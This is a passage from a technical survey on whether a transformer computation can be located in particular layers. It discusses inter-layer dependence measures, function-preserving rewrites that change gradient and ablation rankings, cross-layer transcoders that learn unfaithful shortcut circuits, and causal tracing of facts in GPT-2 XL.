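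| Model | Layers | Ratio at baseline | Ratio at last checkpoint | Deleting δ | Deleting a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| OLMo-1B | 16 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 218 | 18.6 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 11.8 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 10.8 | 2.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
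| Amber-7B | 32 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

The ratio rose in every model, from 0.30–0.43 to 0.52–0.80. For Pythia, the baseline is the randomly initialised network, so even untrained layers considerably affect their neighbours. For OLMo and Amber, it is the earliest released checkpoint. Kim and Lim say the later values come from the end of training, but the last Pythia checkpoint they list is step 64,000, and Garcia uses checkpoints up to step 143,000.

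For sets of six layers, the ratio rose more steeply, from 0.02–0.07 to 0.37–1.40. The six-layer component adds and subtracts 32 versions of the last layer's update, and differences between them can accumulate, so the steeper rise doesn't show that six-layer computations are more important than pairwise ones. Kim and Lim advise against comparing the increases for sets of different sizes. In Pythia-1.4B, the ratios for all sizes stayed near their starting values until the model had trained on about 2.1 billion tokens.

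A large component could still have little influence on the model's predictions. To test this, Kim and Lim subtracted the connected component, U_T, from the stream just after the last layer in the set and let the rest of the model run. For comparison, they subtracted a random vector of the same length. Subtracting U_T did more damage in all 35 comparisons, which covered seven models and sets of two to six layers. For three layers in Pythia-6.9B, it multiplied perplexity by 809, compared with 2.0 for the random vector. The margins were much narrower in Amber-7B, where the factors for four layers, for example, were 1.1 and 1.04.

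For pairs, this deletion leaves the stream at h + g_i(h) + g_j(h), which is what the two layers would produce in parallel. Perplexity then at least doubled in every model, so neighbouring layers cannot in general be treated as parallel branches. However, Kim and Lim give only one figure per model for each set size. Because the earliest layers are so sensitive to disruption, a few pairs may account for much of the increase.

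The comparison with a random vector is also fairly weak. A random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions will usually overlap little with the directions that later layers use, whereas any part of an actual update is more likely to overlap with them. The experiment shows that δ matters for the output, but not that it matters more than the part of the update that layer j would have made anyway. Deleting a portion of g_j(h) with the same norm as δ would be a better test.

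### Dependence through the normaliser

Layer j's update can change even if layer j doesn't use what layer i computed. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that adding any vector to the stream alters later updates in non-linear ways, partly because of the normaliser. As in the earlier example of the gate with RMSNorm, layer j may read different values even in coordinates that layer i didn't change, which makes δ non-zero.

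We can estimate the size of this effect in a simple case. Suppose that layer i's update is at right angles to the stream and r times as long. Suppose also that layer j reads only coordinates that layer i does not change, and responds in proportion to their normalised values. Layer i then increases the length of the stream by a factor of √(1 + r²), and layer j's update shrinks by the same factor. Kim and Lim's ratio would be

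√(1 + r²) − 1.

Liu and colleagues found that the middle layers of Pythia-410M typically turn the stream by about 0.45 radians, or 26 degrees. For an update at right angles to the stream, this corresponds to r ≈ 0.48 and a ratio of about 0.11. Kim and Lim report an average of 0.62 for this model. Rescaling alone is therefore unlikely to explain most of the dependence in the middle of the network, although real layers may not respond in proportion to their input. Rescaling could matter far more in the first and last layers, which turn the stream by close to 90 degrees. Removing layer i's update while holding the normaliser's divisor at its original value would separate the two effects.

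### Where in the network layers depend on each other

For adjacent layers, Csordás and colleagues' layer-skipping measure is the same as Kim and Lim's ratio, except that the two studies combined their results differently. Csordás and colleagues took the largest value over tokens and prompts, which should give higher numbers than an average, yet they found weak effects in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B. The two studies are easier to reconcile if dependence varies with depth. Kim and Lim's figures combine all positions in the network, and in Pythia-410M the connected components of three to six layers became concentrated in early layers just after the first few. Both studies suggest that layers build on each other mostly in the earlier part of a model.

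The number of layers may also matter. In the table above, the ratio for pairs at the last checkpoint is 0.69 and 0.80 in the two 16-layer models but 0.52 to 0.55 in the three with 32 layers. This fits the idea that each layer of a deeper model makes a smaller change, which disturbs the next layer less. But the baseline ratios fall by a similar proportion, so the difference may come from the architecture rather than from what the models learned. Seven models of different widths, trained on different data, are too few to settle this.

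Kim and Lim acknowledge that they measured dependence only between neighbouring layers and left dependence between distant ones largely unexplored. Csordás and colleagues found that layers that build directly on each other are not necessarily close together. Both methods skip layers, which gives the remaining ones inputs they would not normally receive. Kim and Lim do not claim that stronger dependence improves a model's performance, since it might just appear as the model learns tasks that require several steps.

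Present evidence suggests that moving a whole layer's work to a neighbouring layer would usually change the output of these seven models, though it might be easier in the second half of a model like Llama 3.1 70B. This may not hold for individual steps, because a layer's update combines the work of thousands of units, and some of them may not depend on the previous layer even when δ for the whole layer is large. To find out whether the step from "Poland" to "Warsaw" could move from layer 19 of GPT-2 to layer 18, a researcher would have to measure how much that part of layer 19's update depends on layer 18's update.

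## Which measures of location change when the network is rewritten

Experiments on where a computation takes place usually produce a number for each layer, such as the length of the layer's update or the damage from removing the layer. Rewriting the network in new coordinates changes some of these numbers, even though every step stays in its layer. If a measure ranks layer 19 highest before the rewrite and layer 3 highest afterwards, the ranking partly reflects an arbitrary choice of coordinates and is poor evidence that a step takes place in layer 19.

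Three of the exact rewrites described earlier are useful tests because they don't move any computation between layers. One rotates the whole residual stream, another trades scale between a head's query and key matrices, and the third multiplies the stream after each layer k by a factor a_k. The table shows how eight common measures respond, assuming the normalisers' gains are already part of the matrices.

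| Measure for a layer | Rotation of the stream | Trade of scale in a head | Rescaling by depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the update | Same | Same | Changes |
| Size of the Jacobian | Same | Same | Changes |
| Norm of the gradient | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Gradient times weight | Depends on the version | Same | Same |
| Direct logit attribution | Same | Same | Same only if it includes the later factors |
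| Accuracy of a retrained linear probe | Same | Same | Same |
| Token rank after the final normaliser | Same | Same | Same |
| Damage from removing the layer | Same | Same | Changes unless the factor stays |

Mazaheri derived the entries for the Jacobian and the token rank under rescaling by depth. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, derived the entries for gradients under trades of scale. The others follow from the equations for each rewrite. The entry for probes assumes that the researcher trains a new probe on the rewritten network, without a penalty on the size of the probe's weights.

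Rescaling by depth changes more measures than any other rewrite. In Mazaheri's check on Qwen3.5-9B, where the factor doubles at layer 20, every update from that layer onwards enters the stream at twice its original length. The matrix J_k from the Jacobian lens becomes (a_L/a_k)J_k, where a_k is the factor at layer k and L is the last layer. Its average diagonal entry doubled at layer 19 and stayed the same at layer 20, as the formula predicts. The percentile ranks of tokens changed by at most 0.000004. Some measures are easy to repair. For example, the factor cancels if we divide the length of an update by the length of the stream that the layer receives.

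### Gradients and the scale of the weights

A gradient here is the derivative of the model's prediction error with respect to its weights. Researchers often treat a large gradient as a sign that a component matters, for instance when they prune a model's least important attention heads.

Multiplying a head's query matrix by c and its key matrix by 1/c leaves its attention scores unchanged. The gradients change in the opposite direction to the weights. If c is 10, adding 0.01 to an entry of the new query matrix has the same effect as adding 0.001 to the old one, so the gradient is a tenth as large. If the original gradients have norms q and k, the head's combined gradient norm becomes

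√(q²/c² + c²k²).

Rescaling can make a head's gradient norm as large as we like, but no smaller than √(2qk). Kim proves that it can therefore produce any ranking of heads with nonzero gradients. The same argument extends to whole layers. To put the layers in a chosen order, we can leave the lowest-ranked layer alone and work up the ranking, rescaling a head in each layer until that layer's gradient norm exceeds that of the layer ranked just below it.

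Kim used a rescaling to exactly reverse the gradient ranking of the 12 heads in a layer of DistilBERT, a small text model. The scaling factors lay between 0.159 and 4.53, and no logit changed by more than 0.000008. In a larger set of 66 tests, each on one layer of a text classifier, Kim compared the three heads with the largest gradients before and after a rescaling. In the median test, only one head was in the top three both times. Ranking heads by how much ablating them changed the output gave the same top three before and after the rescaling in all 66 tests.

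These differences can affect how someone modifies a model. Kim also ranked all the heads in a classifier together and pruned the 15% with the smallest gradients. For one model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, the rankings from the original and rewritten weights differed on four of the 22 heads to prune. Pruning by the original ranking reduced accuracy to 50.92%, which is about chance, while pruning by the ranking from the rewritten weights left it at 94.84%. This was the largest gap in 14 such tests. It shows that the scale that training happens to give the weights is not always the best one for measurement.

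Kim chose the rescaling factors in these tests, and trained models may not differ this much without deliberate rescaling. In eight public models, the factors needed to balance the paired matrices were only between 0.837 and 1.077. But even the mildest rescaling Kim tested changed some rankings, and model compression tools routinely rescale weights in similar ways before anyone measures a gradient.

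Multiplying each gradient by its weight removes the problem when the rewrite only trades scale between weights, because (cW)(∇/c) = W∇. One version of this score adds up the absolute products of individual weights and their gradients. Another multiplies the norm of a whole matrix by the norm of its gradient, and it also gave identical top-three lists in all 66 tests. Kim notes that neither version stays the same under every change of coordinates. If two weights are (1, 1) and their gradients are (1, −1), the absolute products add up to 2. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees changes the weights to (√2, 0) and the gradients to (0, −√2), and the sum becomes 0. The product of the norms is 2 in both cases, but it can change if the rewrite stretches some directions more than others.

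A gradient norm might still be informative about a model whose weights nobody has rescaled. *CascadeFormer* (2026) tested whether small gradients make the later layers of a transformer unimportant. Equalizing the layers' gradient norms during training did not make the later layers more important, and it reduced what the deep layers contributed. Running the last four layers of an eight-layer model twice, with the same weights, did make them more important. The paper concludes that a layer's importance depends on the number of paths by which gradients reach it, and that gradient size is only correlated with importance. However, repeating the layers also gives them more computation to do, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of the paths.

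### Removing a layer from a rescaled network

Measuring the output after removing a layer seems less dependent on coordinates, because the removal changes what the network does. A rotation or a trade of scale within a head doesn't affect the result. But under rescaling by depth, two ways of removing a layer can give different answers.

Suppose that we replace layer m with the identity, so that the stream passes through unchanged. In the original network, the stream after the next layer is

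h_{m−1} + F_{m+1}(norm(h_{m−1})).

In the rewritten network, layer m was also responsible for multiplying the stream by a_m/a_{m−1}. Without that factor, the stream after the next layer is

a_{m+1}[(a_{m−1}/a_m)h_{m−1} + F_{m+1}(norm(h_{m−1}))].

The factor outside the brackets is harmless because the later layers' weights compensate for it. The factor inside scales the old stream relative to the new update and every later one.

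For example, suppose the stream has two coordinates, which are the logits for "Paris" and "Warsaw". The stream before layer m is (4, 0), layer m adds (1, 0), and the next layer adds (0, 2) to any stream that points towards "Paris". The rewrite uses a factor of 1 before layer m and a factor of 4 from layer m onwards.

| Network | Output with layer m | Output without layer m |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (5, 2) | (4, 2) |
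| Rewritten, with layer m replaced by the identity | (20, 8) | (4, 8) |
| Rewritten, with the factor of 4 kept | (20, 8) | (16, 8) |

Both complete networks answer "Paris", and their outputs are identical after the final normaliser. Removing layer m leaves the answer unchanged in the original network but changes it to "Warsaw" in the rewritten one, unless we keep the factor of 4. A researcher who removed the whole layer from the rewritten network, including that factor, would conclude that the layer was essential, although it only strengthened an answer that already ranked first.

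This case doesn't arise in an ordinary transformer, because every skip connection adds the old stream with a coefficient of 1. Removing a layer is then well defined, but the result depends on how the architecture combines the old stream with the updates, and the network's outputs do not determine that. The connected component that Kim and Lim define for three or more layers has the same weakness, because calculating it requires running the network with layers removed.

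### Credit for a write that a later layer erases

Direct logit attribution gives a component the same credit for a logit after a network is rescaled by depth, provided the researcher multiplies the component's output by every factor the residual stream acquires between that component and the end of the network. This credit can still be misleading, because a later layer may remove what an earlier one wrote.

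Suppose that layer 3 writes a vector v that would add 5 to the logit for "Paris". Layers 4 to 9 use v for some other purpose, and layer 10 then reads it and writes −v. Direct logit attribution credits layer 3 with 5 and layer 10 with −5. But if we cancel v as soon as layer 3 has written it, layer 10 writes nothing. Apart from any effect through layers 4 to 9, the logit for "Paris" does not change, because layer 10 was already removing v before the output.

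A similar example shows that the network's function does not determine the credits. If no layer between 3 and 10 reads v, and there are no normalisers, we can delete both the write and the erasure without changing any output, but the credits change from 5 and −5 to zero.

Erasure also occurs in trained models. In one four-layer transformer, six attention heads in layer 2 remove about 90% of what a head in layer 0 writes, and most of this removal stops when they can no longer read that head's output. Direct logit attribution still assigns the layer 0 head a positive contribution to predicting "State" after a sentence that ends in "Michigan". Replacing the head's input with unrelated text leaves this contribution almost unchanged, so it cannot reflect information the head got from the word "Michigan".

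### Readouts that survive rescaling but disagree

Token rank and probe accuracy pass all three tests in the table, but passing them does not make a measure good at locating computations. A measure that gave every layer the same score would pass too. A useful measure should also change when a step really moves to another layer.

In the small network described earlier, the gate writes 1 when a and b are both 1. Moving the gate from layer 1 to layer 2 changes the length of each layer's update. However, a linear probe can detect whether both inputs are 1 before any layer has run, by checking whether a + b is greater than 1.5, and its accuracy is 100% at every depth in both networks. Probe accuracy is unaffected by every change of coordinates here, but it provides no information about where the gate is.

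Mazaheri gives an example from a large model, Qwen3.6-27B, in which two acceptable readouts peak at different layers. The experiment measured how much more visible a passage's language was when the task required it than under the control prompt. Both readouts use the rank of the language's name among 248,320 tokens after the final normaliser. The difference between the prompts peaks at layer 26 when the rank is expressed as a percentile, but at layer 41 when its logarithm is used. Across layers, the two profiles have a correlation of only 0.581.

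The two scales weight improvements differently, as two hypothetical changes in rank show:

| Change in rank | Gain in percentile rank | Gain on the logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From 100,000th to 50,000th | 0.201 | 0.3 |
| From 1,000th to 1st | 0.004 | 3.0 |

Percentile rank mostly measures how far a token rises through the bulk of the vocabulary. By layers 40 to 44, 92% of the readings under the prompt that required the language were already above 0.999, which left almost no room for improvement. The logarithmic scale gives more weight to the final part of the rise. Its value was 1.22 at layer 26 and 3.50 at layer 41.

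One good reason to prefer the logarithmic readout here is that layer 41 lies inside the window Mazaheri found by patching, and the behavioural version of that test did not use token ranks. But this evidence comes from a separate experiment, and invariance alone would not have settled the choice. If the question had been when the language first rises above most of the vocabulary, the percentile might have been more suitable.

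Changing the readout can reverse the direction of an effect. When the prompt told the model which language to assume, the passage's actual language ranked about 4 percentile points higher than under the control prompt, but its log-probability relative to similarly common words was 1.26 lower.

A patch can change a readout a lot but have little effect on the answer. At layer 39, Mazaheri patched the whole stream, the attention output, and one attention head in separate runs. All three patches moved the readout by nearly the same amount, between 1.63 and 1.83 on the logarithmic scale. But the effect on the model's preference for the predicted answer was 2.56 for the stream, 0.44 for the attention output, and 0.35 for the head.

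### Why rankings of important layers disagree

Researchers also rank layers by their general importance. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (Abbes, Islah and colleagues, 2026) compares a ranking from ablation with one from fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. The ablation ranking uses how much the model's error increases when a layer is bypassed, and the fine-tuning ranking uses how much the layer's weights change. This change in weights is sometimes called update size, but it is different from the layer's update to the stream.

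They calculated the rank correlation between the two measures on ten tasks and averaged the results for each model. A correlation of −1 would mean the rankings were exact opposites. The comparison included Mamba models, which carry information along a text in a recurrent state instead of using attention.

| Models | Number of layers | Correlation between rankings | Share of ablation damage from the first layer |
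|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B to 8B (three models) | 16–32 | −0.74 to −0.48 | 32–54% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B (five models) | 28–40 | −0.47 to −0.06 | 60–94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | +0.01 | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | +0.07 | 60% |
| Mamba, 130M to 2.8B (four models) | 24–64 | +0.22 to +0.28 | 7–30% |

In the smaller transformers, ablation mostly picks out early layers, while fine-tuning changes late layers most. The average correlation between the two measures was −0.39 across the eight transformers up to 14B. Leaving out the first layer only weakened it to −0.35, so that layer does not fully explain the negative correlation. In transformers, gradient norms correlated moderately with ablation (+0.47) and negatively with the changes from fine-tuning (−0.66).

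Abbes and colleagues explain the disagreement by describing the gradient as a tangent, the fine-tuning change as a chord, and ablation as a jump. The gradient is the slope of the error at the current weights, the fine-tuning change is the distance to the weights where training ends, and ablation compares the error at two points that may be far apart. These measures can disagree even in a simple case. Suppose two layers have one weight each, both equal to 1, and changing a weight by d changes the error by gd + ½λd², where g is the gradient and λ is the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes.

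| Layer | g | λ | Size of the gradient | Change that minimises the error | Increase in error when the weight becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 60 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The three measurements are all correct, but they rank the layers differently. Layer A ranks first by gradient and by ablation because the error rises steeply when its weight changes. For the same reason, training moves that weight only a short distance, so layer B ranks first by fine-tuning change.

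The averages don't show how much the models differ. Qwen3-14B has almost no correlation, at −0.06, and the two largest transformers have none. When Abbes and colleagues restricted both measures to the same sublayer, the correlations stayed negative in Llama-3.1-8B, at −0.58 for attention and −0.27 for the MLP. In Qwen3-8B they were −0.07 for attention and +0.15 for the MLP. The disagreement between the measures may therefore depend on the model family and on which sublayers the researcher compares.

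The main results used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to each weight matrix. Fine-tuning all the weights of 13 models, including two with other recurrent designs, gave correlations with the same sign in every case. But the size of a weight change depends on coordinates. Kim shows that if we scale up one of two paired matrices and scale down the other to compensate, an ordinary gradient step changes their product by a different amount than it would have without the rescaling. Abbes and colleagues partly address this by dividing each change by the size of the original weights, and their conclusion did not change.

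Ablation and activation patching can also disagree. Suppose that layer 5 writes +2 on a prompt about France and −2 on one about Poland, layer 9 writes +1 and −1, and the model chooses its answer from the sign of the total. Removing layer 5 leaves +1 or −1, so both answers remain correct and the layer appears unnecessary. But patching layer 5's output from the Poland prompt into the France prompt makes the total −2 + 1 = −1, which changes the answer.

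*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) analyses an idealised version of this situation. It concludes that a component may be important even if ablating it has no effect, and may be unnecessary even if patching it has a large effect. The theory includes a measure of how strongly the effects of several ablations interact. Across 39 sets of ablations in five trained networks, this measure reliably indicated where the idealised model would be more or less accurate. A threshold that seemed to separate the model's successes from its failures in the first 14 sets did not hold in the other 25.

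## When the explanatory model puts a computation in the wrong layer

Gradients, ablations and readouts all come from the trained network itself. Some researchers instead train a second model to imitate parts of the network in a more interpretable form, and use it to work out which steps the network performs and in what order. The second model can closely match the network's activations and still perform a step in a different layer. Using it to locate that step would then give the wrong layer for the original network.

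### How a cross-layer transcoder works

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a vector of activations. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP sublayer's output from its input (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024). In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder, a version that covers all layers at once.

Let x_k be the residual stream at layer k and y_k the output of that layer's MLP. The transcoder computes the strengths of its layer-k features as

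z_k = JumpReLU(E_k x_k),

where the matrix E_k reads from the stream, and JumpReLU keeps each number that exceeds a threshold and replaces the rest with zero. It then predicts the MLP's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ_k = D_{1→k} z_1 + D_{2→k} z_2 + … + D_{k→k} z_k.

Each feature therefore reads at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Training minimises

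Σ_k ‖y_k − ŷ_k‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖d_i‖ · z_i),

where the second sum runs over the features of all layers, and d_i joins all the vectors that feature i writes, at every layer, into one long vector. Since tanh levels off at 1, the second term comes close to counting the active features.

The largest transcoder for Anthropic's 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the model's MLPs with it, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of their test prompts.

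### Drawing an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how features interact on a single prompt. To draw one, Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their values in the original model, and add a correction wherever the transcoder's prediction was wrong. The substitute's activations and outputs then match the original's exactly, and the features' thresholds are its only remaining nonlinearity.

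The nodes of the graph are the active features, the token embeddings, the corrections and the logits. The edge from feature s to feature t has the value

z_s · w_{s→t},

where w_{s→t} measures how strongly the vectors that s writes point in the direction that t reads, after the skip connections and attention heads have carried them forward. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. Ameisen and colleagues then remove the least influential nodes, which typically leaves a tenth of them and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

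Matching the original model's outputs does not guarantee that the substitute uses the same mechanisms. For localisation, it also matters that the graph places a feature at the layer where it reads, even if it writes mostly to much later layers.

### A two-step computation in one step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, shows what can go wrong in a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. Its four inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 or −1, and the task is to decide whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The network has two layers, each with only an MLP. Layer 1 compares the members of each pair:

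e₁ = ReLU(a − b − 1), e₂ = ReLU(b − a − 1), e₃ = ReLU(c − d − 1), e₄ = ReLU(d − c − 1).

If a is 1 and b is −1, e₁ equals 1, and in every other case it equals 0. Layer 2 then combines the comparisons:

r = ReLU(e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ − 1).

The result r is 1 only if both pairs differ. Without layer 1, the unit in layer 2 would compute ReLU(−1) = 0, so everything layer 2 writes depends on layer 1, and the two layers do not act as parallel branches.

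A cross-layer transcoder can nevertheless obtain r in one step. The feature

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

equals 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other fifteen inputs. It can read at layer 1, write e₁ and e₃ to the output of layer 1, and write r straight to the output of layer 2. Twelve features of this kind, one for each input in which at least one pair differs, reproduce everything that both layers write.

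| | True circuit | Twelve-feature substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Active at layer 1 for (1, −1, 1, −1) | e₁ and e₃ | One feature that matches the whole input |
| Active at layer 2 | r | Nothing |
| Route to the result | Inputs, then comparisons, then r | Inputs, then r |
| Average number active over all inputs | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The transcoder in the paper learned a more compact table. It had 32 features available at each layer and trained on all sixteen inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight features at layer 1 and none at layer 2. Four of the eight matched the inputs in which both pairs differ, and each of the other four detected a pair whose members were equal.

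The paper also trained a separate transcoder for each layer. These transcoders reconstructed the network perfectly too, and the one for layer 2 read only the comparisons e₁ to e₄, as the real layer does. The design did not guarantee this, since the skip connection also carries a, b, c and d to layer 2, so the transcoder there could have matched whole inputs and produced the result without using the comparisons.

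The cross-layer transcoder in effect changes the computation so that its second step happens in layer 1. This supports the second view's claim that a function does not determine where its steps occur. But anyone who used the transcoder to explain the original network would place the second step in the wrong layer, because that network's weights put it in layer 2.

### Why the shortcut is cheaper

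The sparsity penalty makes this error more likely. Suppose that an active feature of strength 1 already writes a vector of length 1 at its own layer, and that the transcoder must also write a vector of length 1 at the next layer. If we ignore the tanh, using a new feature for the second vector adds 1 to the penalty. Using the existing feature adds only √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41, because the two vectors concatenated have length √2. For vectors of length 1 at N layers, the penalty is √N with one feature and N with N separate features.

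The tanh makes the difference larger. With c = 1, a new feature adds 0.76 to the penalty, while extending the existing one adds 0.13.

The paper suggests fixing this by adding up the lengths of a feature's vectors, as Lindsey and colleagues did for crosscoders, but did not test the change. If the sum stays inside the tanh, extending the feature in our example still adds only 0.20. In an online discussion, one reader reported trying a version of this change on transcoders for Qwen 3 and seeing little difference in how the active features were spread over the layers.

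Some transcoders replace the penalty with a fixed budget. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) pools the features of all layers and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so the number active at each layer can vary. A feature takes up one place in this budget no matter how many layers it writes to, so the shortcut is still available. Another proposal from the ICML paper is to let features write only to the next few layers. This would prevent long jumps but still allow the jump from layer 1 to layer 2 in the small network.

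### Evidence from language models

Nobody knows the true circuit in a language model, so the paper compared cross-layer transcoders with per-layer ones. It trained both kinds on the smallest GPT-2. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers at every layer. The paper also compared existing transcoders for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts. Features in the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder made nearly all of the contribution to the most likely token, whereas with the per-layer transcoders the contribution built up steadily through the network.

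These results fit the idea that cross-layer transcoders move later steps into early layers, but they could have another explanation. If a feature appears early and later layers only maintain or amplify it, a cross-layer transcoder can correctly represent it once, at the layer where it first appears. Early layers would then have more features even if the transcoder skipped no steps.

A case study of Gemma 2 2B gives more specific evidence. The model has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the per-layer graph, one group of features promotes forms of "sell" and another promotes present-tense verbs in lists. The second group was active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing the second group changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

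The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to this group. Its features for "sell" connected mainly to the first two layers, which suggests the model looks up a memorised text. In their abstract, the researchers call the evidence from language models preliminary, and they accept that the cross-layer account could be the correct one. The two transcoders came from different projects, so they may differ for reasons unrelated to writing across layers.

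### A wrong mechanism in the right layer

A transcoder can also misrepresent a computation without moving it. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, considers a single layer that computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input:

|x_j| = ReLU(x_j) + ReLU(−x_j).

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these units. Olah then made one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for about 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that recognises p as a whole and writes p:

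p · ReLU(λ p·x − b).

This gives the right output for p with one active feature instead of three, but the original layer does not treat p specially. With λ = 1 and b = 2, the feature writes 1 to each of the first three coordinates. If we lower the first coordinate of the input to 0.5, the original layer outputs (0.5, 1, 1) in those coordinates, while the feature writes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

The two mechanisms have different Jacobians at p because each output in the original layer depends only on its own input. When Olah penalised differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's, the memorising feature disappeared, though some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah calls the note very preliminary and does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in models with superposition.

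Olah also points out that a transcoder can diverge only so far when it has to predict the true activations after every step. A cross-layer transcoder can diverge further, because it can predict a later layer's output from an earlier layer's input.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured how similar a per-layer transcoder's Jacobian is to the MLP's in Gemma 3 4B. The similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. Almost all of that similarity came from features that closely resemble single neurons.

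In two public cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any one neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This has been taken as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections do not reflect the original computation. But if several layers compute a feature together, that feature should combine many neurons and resemble none of them closely. The correlation is therefore consistent with both a shortcut in the transcoder and genuine cross-layer superposition.

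### Shorter graphs and the developers' warnings

Researchers accept these risks because cross-layer transcoders make graphs much easier to read. In two graphs that Ameisen and colleagues drew for one prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path through seven nodes that all represented Copenhagen, which the cross-layer graph reduced to features at layer 1.

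In the per-layer graph of the same example, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other. Ameisen and colleagues note that the cross-layer graph does not show this exchange and that, if it also happens in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had warned in 2024, before the company published any such graphs, that the causal description from this approach "likely differs from that of the underlying model".

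### Checking the graph on the original model

Ameisen and colleagues use a graph to generate hypotheses, then test them by changing features in the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that this makes the test partly independent of the substitute, because a misleading substitute would tend to predict effects that the original model does not show. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of ablating the first.

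One layer after a change, the original model and the substitute moved in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Per-layer transcoders did about as well on this measure, so their longer graphs did not make them clearly more faithful.

Some of these tests are also easy to pass. Ameisen and colleagues explain that an experiment with fixed attention will almost certainly confirm a direct edge between two features, because the experimenter adds or removes a vector that the second feature reads. It is more informative to check whether the effects on further features match the predictions.

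In the small Boolean network, a test can appear to confirm the wrong circuit. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the twelve-feature substitute has one active feature, and the graph predicts that suppressing it will lower r from 1 to 0. If we remove what the feature writes to both layers, r falls because we have removed r directly. If we remove only what it writes to layer 1, e₁ and e₃ disappear, the real layer 2 computes ReLU(−1) = 0, and r still falls.

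The second result contradicts the substitute, where r does not depend on e₁ and e₃ and so should have stayed at 1. A researcher can notice this only by asking which route the effect took. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several layers for an intervention and kept the one with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a feature matters, but it gives less evidence about where the model computes that feature.

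Redundancy also limits what testing features one at a time can show. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that the features of a cross-layer transcoder are so redundant that ablating a single one usually has no effect. On average, only about 185 features had any effect in Gemma 2 2B and about 255 in Llama 3.2 1B.

### Whether unusual inputs expose the error

In the discussion of the Boolean network, another reader proposed testing inputs other than 1 and −1. A faithful substitute should still give the right output on these, and the reader expected the cross-layer transcoder to fail. The twelve-feature substitute does fail when a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1. The original network computes e₁ = 2 and therefore r = 1. The substitute also computes e₁ = 2, but none of its features that write r is active, so it gives r = 0.

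One of the researchers welcomed the idea but replied that faithfulness requires more than correct outputs on new inputs. Two models could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. The reader answered that unfaithfulness matters only when it leads to wrong predictions about behaviour on unusual inputs.

Their disagreement depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to predict a model's answers may not mind if the substitute gets the same answers by a different computation. But a researcher who wants to monitor the comparisons e₁ to e₄, or correct them before they reach layer 2, needs to know that the original network uses them.

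## Whether interventions single out one layer

The first view depends on interventions showing definitely where a network performs a step. Mazaheri's patches did show this, although the location was a window of layers. A harder test is whether different interventions on the same weights point to the same layers. Researchers have studied this most closely for factual recall. They first traced facts to a group of middle layers, then found that they could change those facts by intervening on many other layers.

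### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They used it mainly on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, with prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The method takes three runs:

1. The model reads the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves its activations.
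2. The experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" and runs the model again, which makes the answer "Seattle" much less likely.
3. The experimenter repeats the noisy run but restores one saved activation, then measures how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points.

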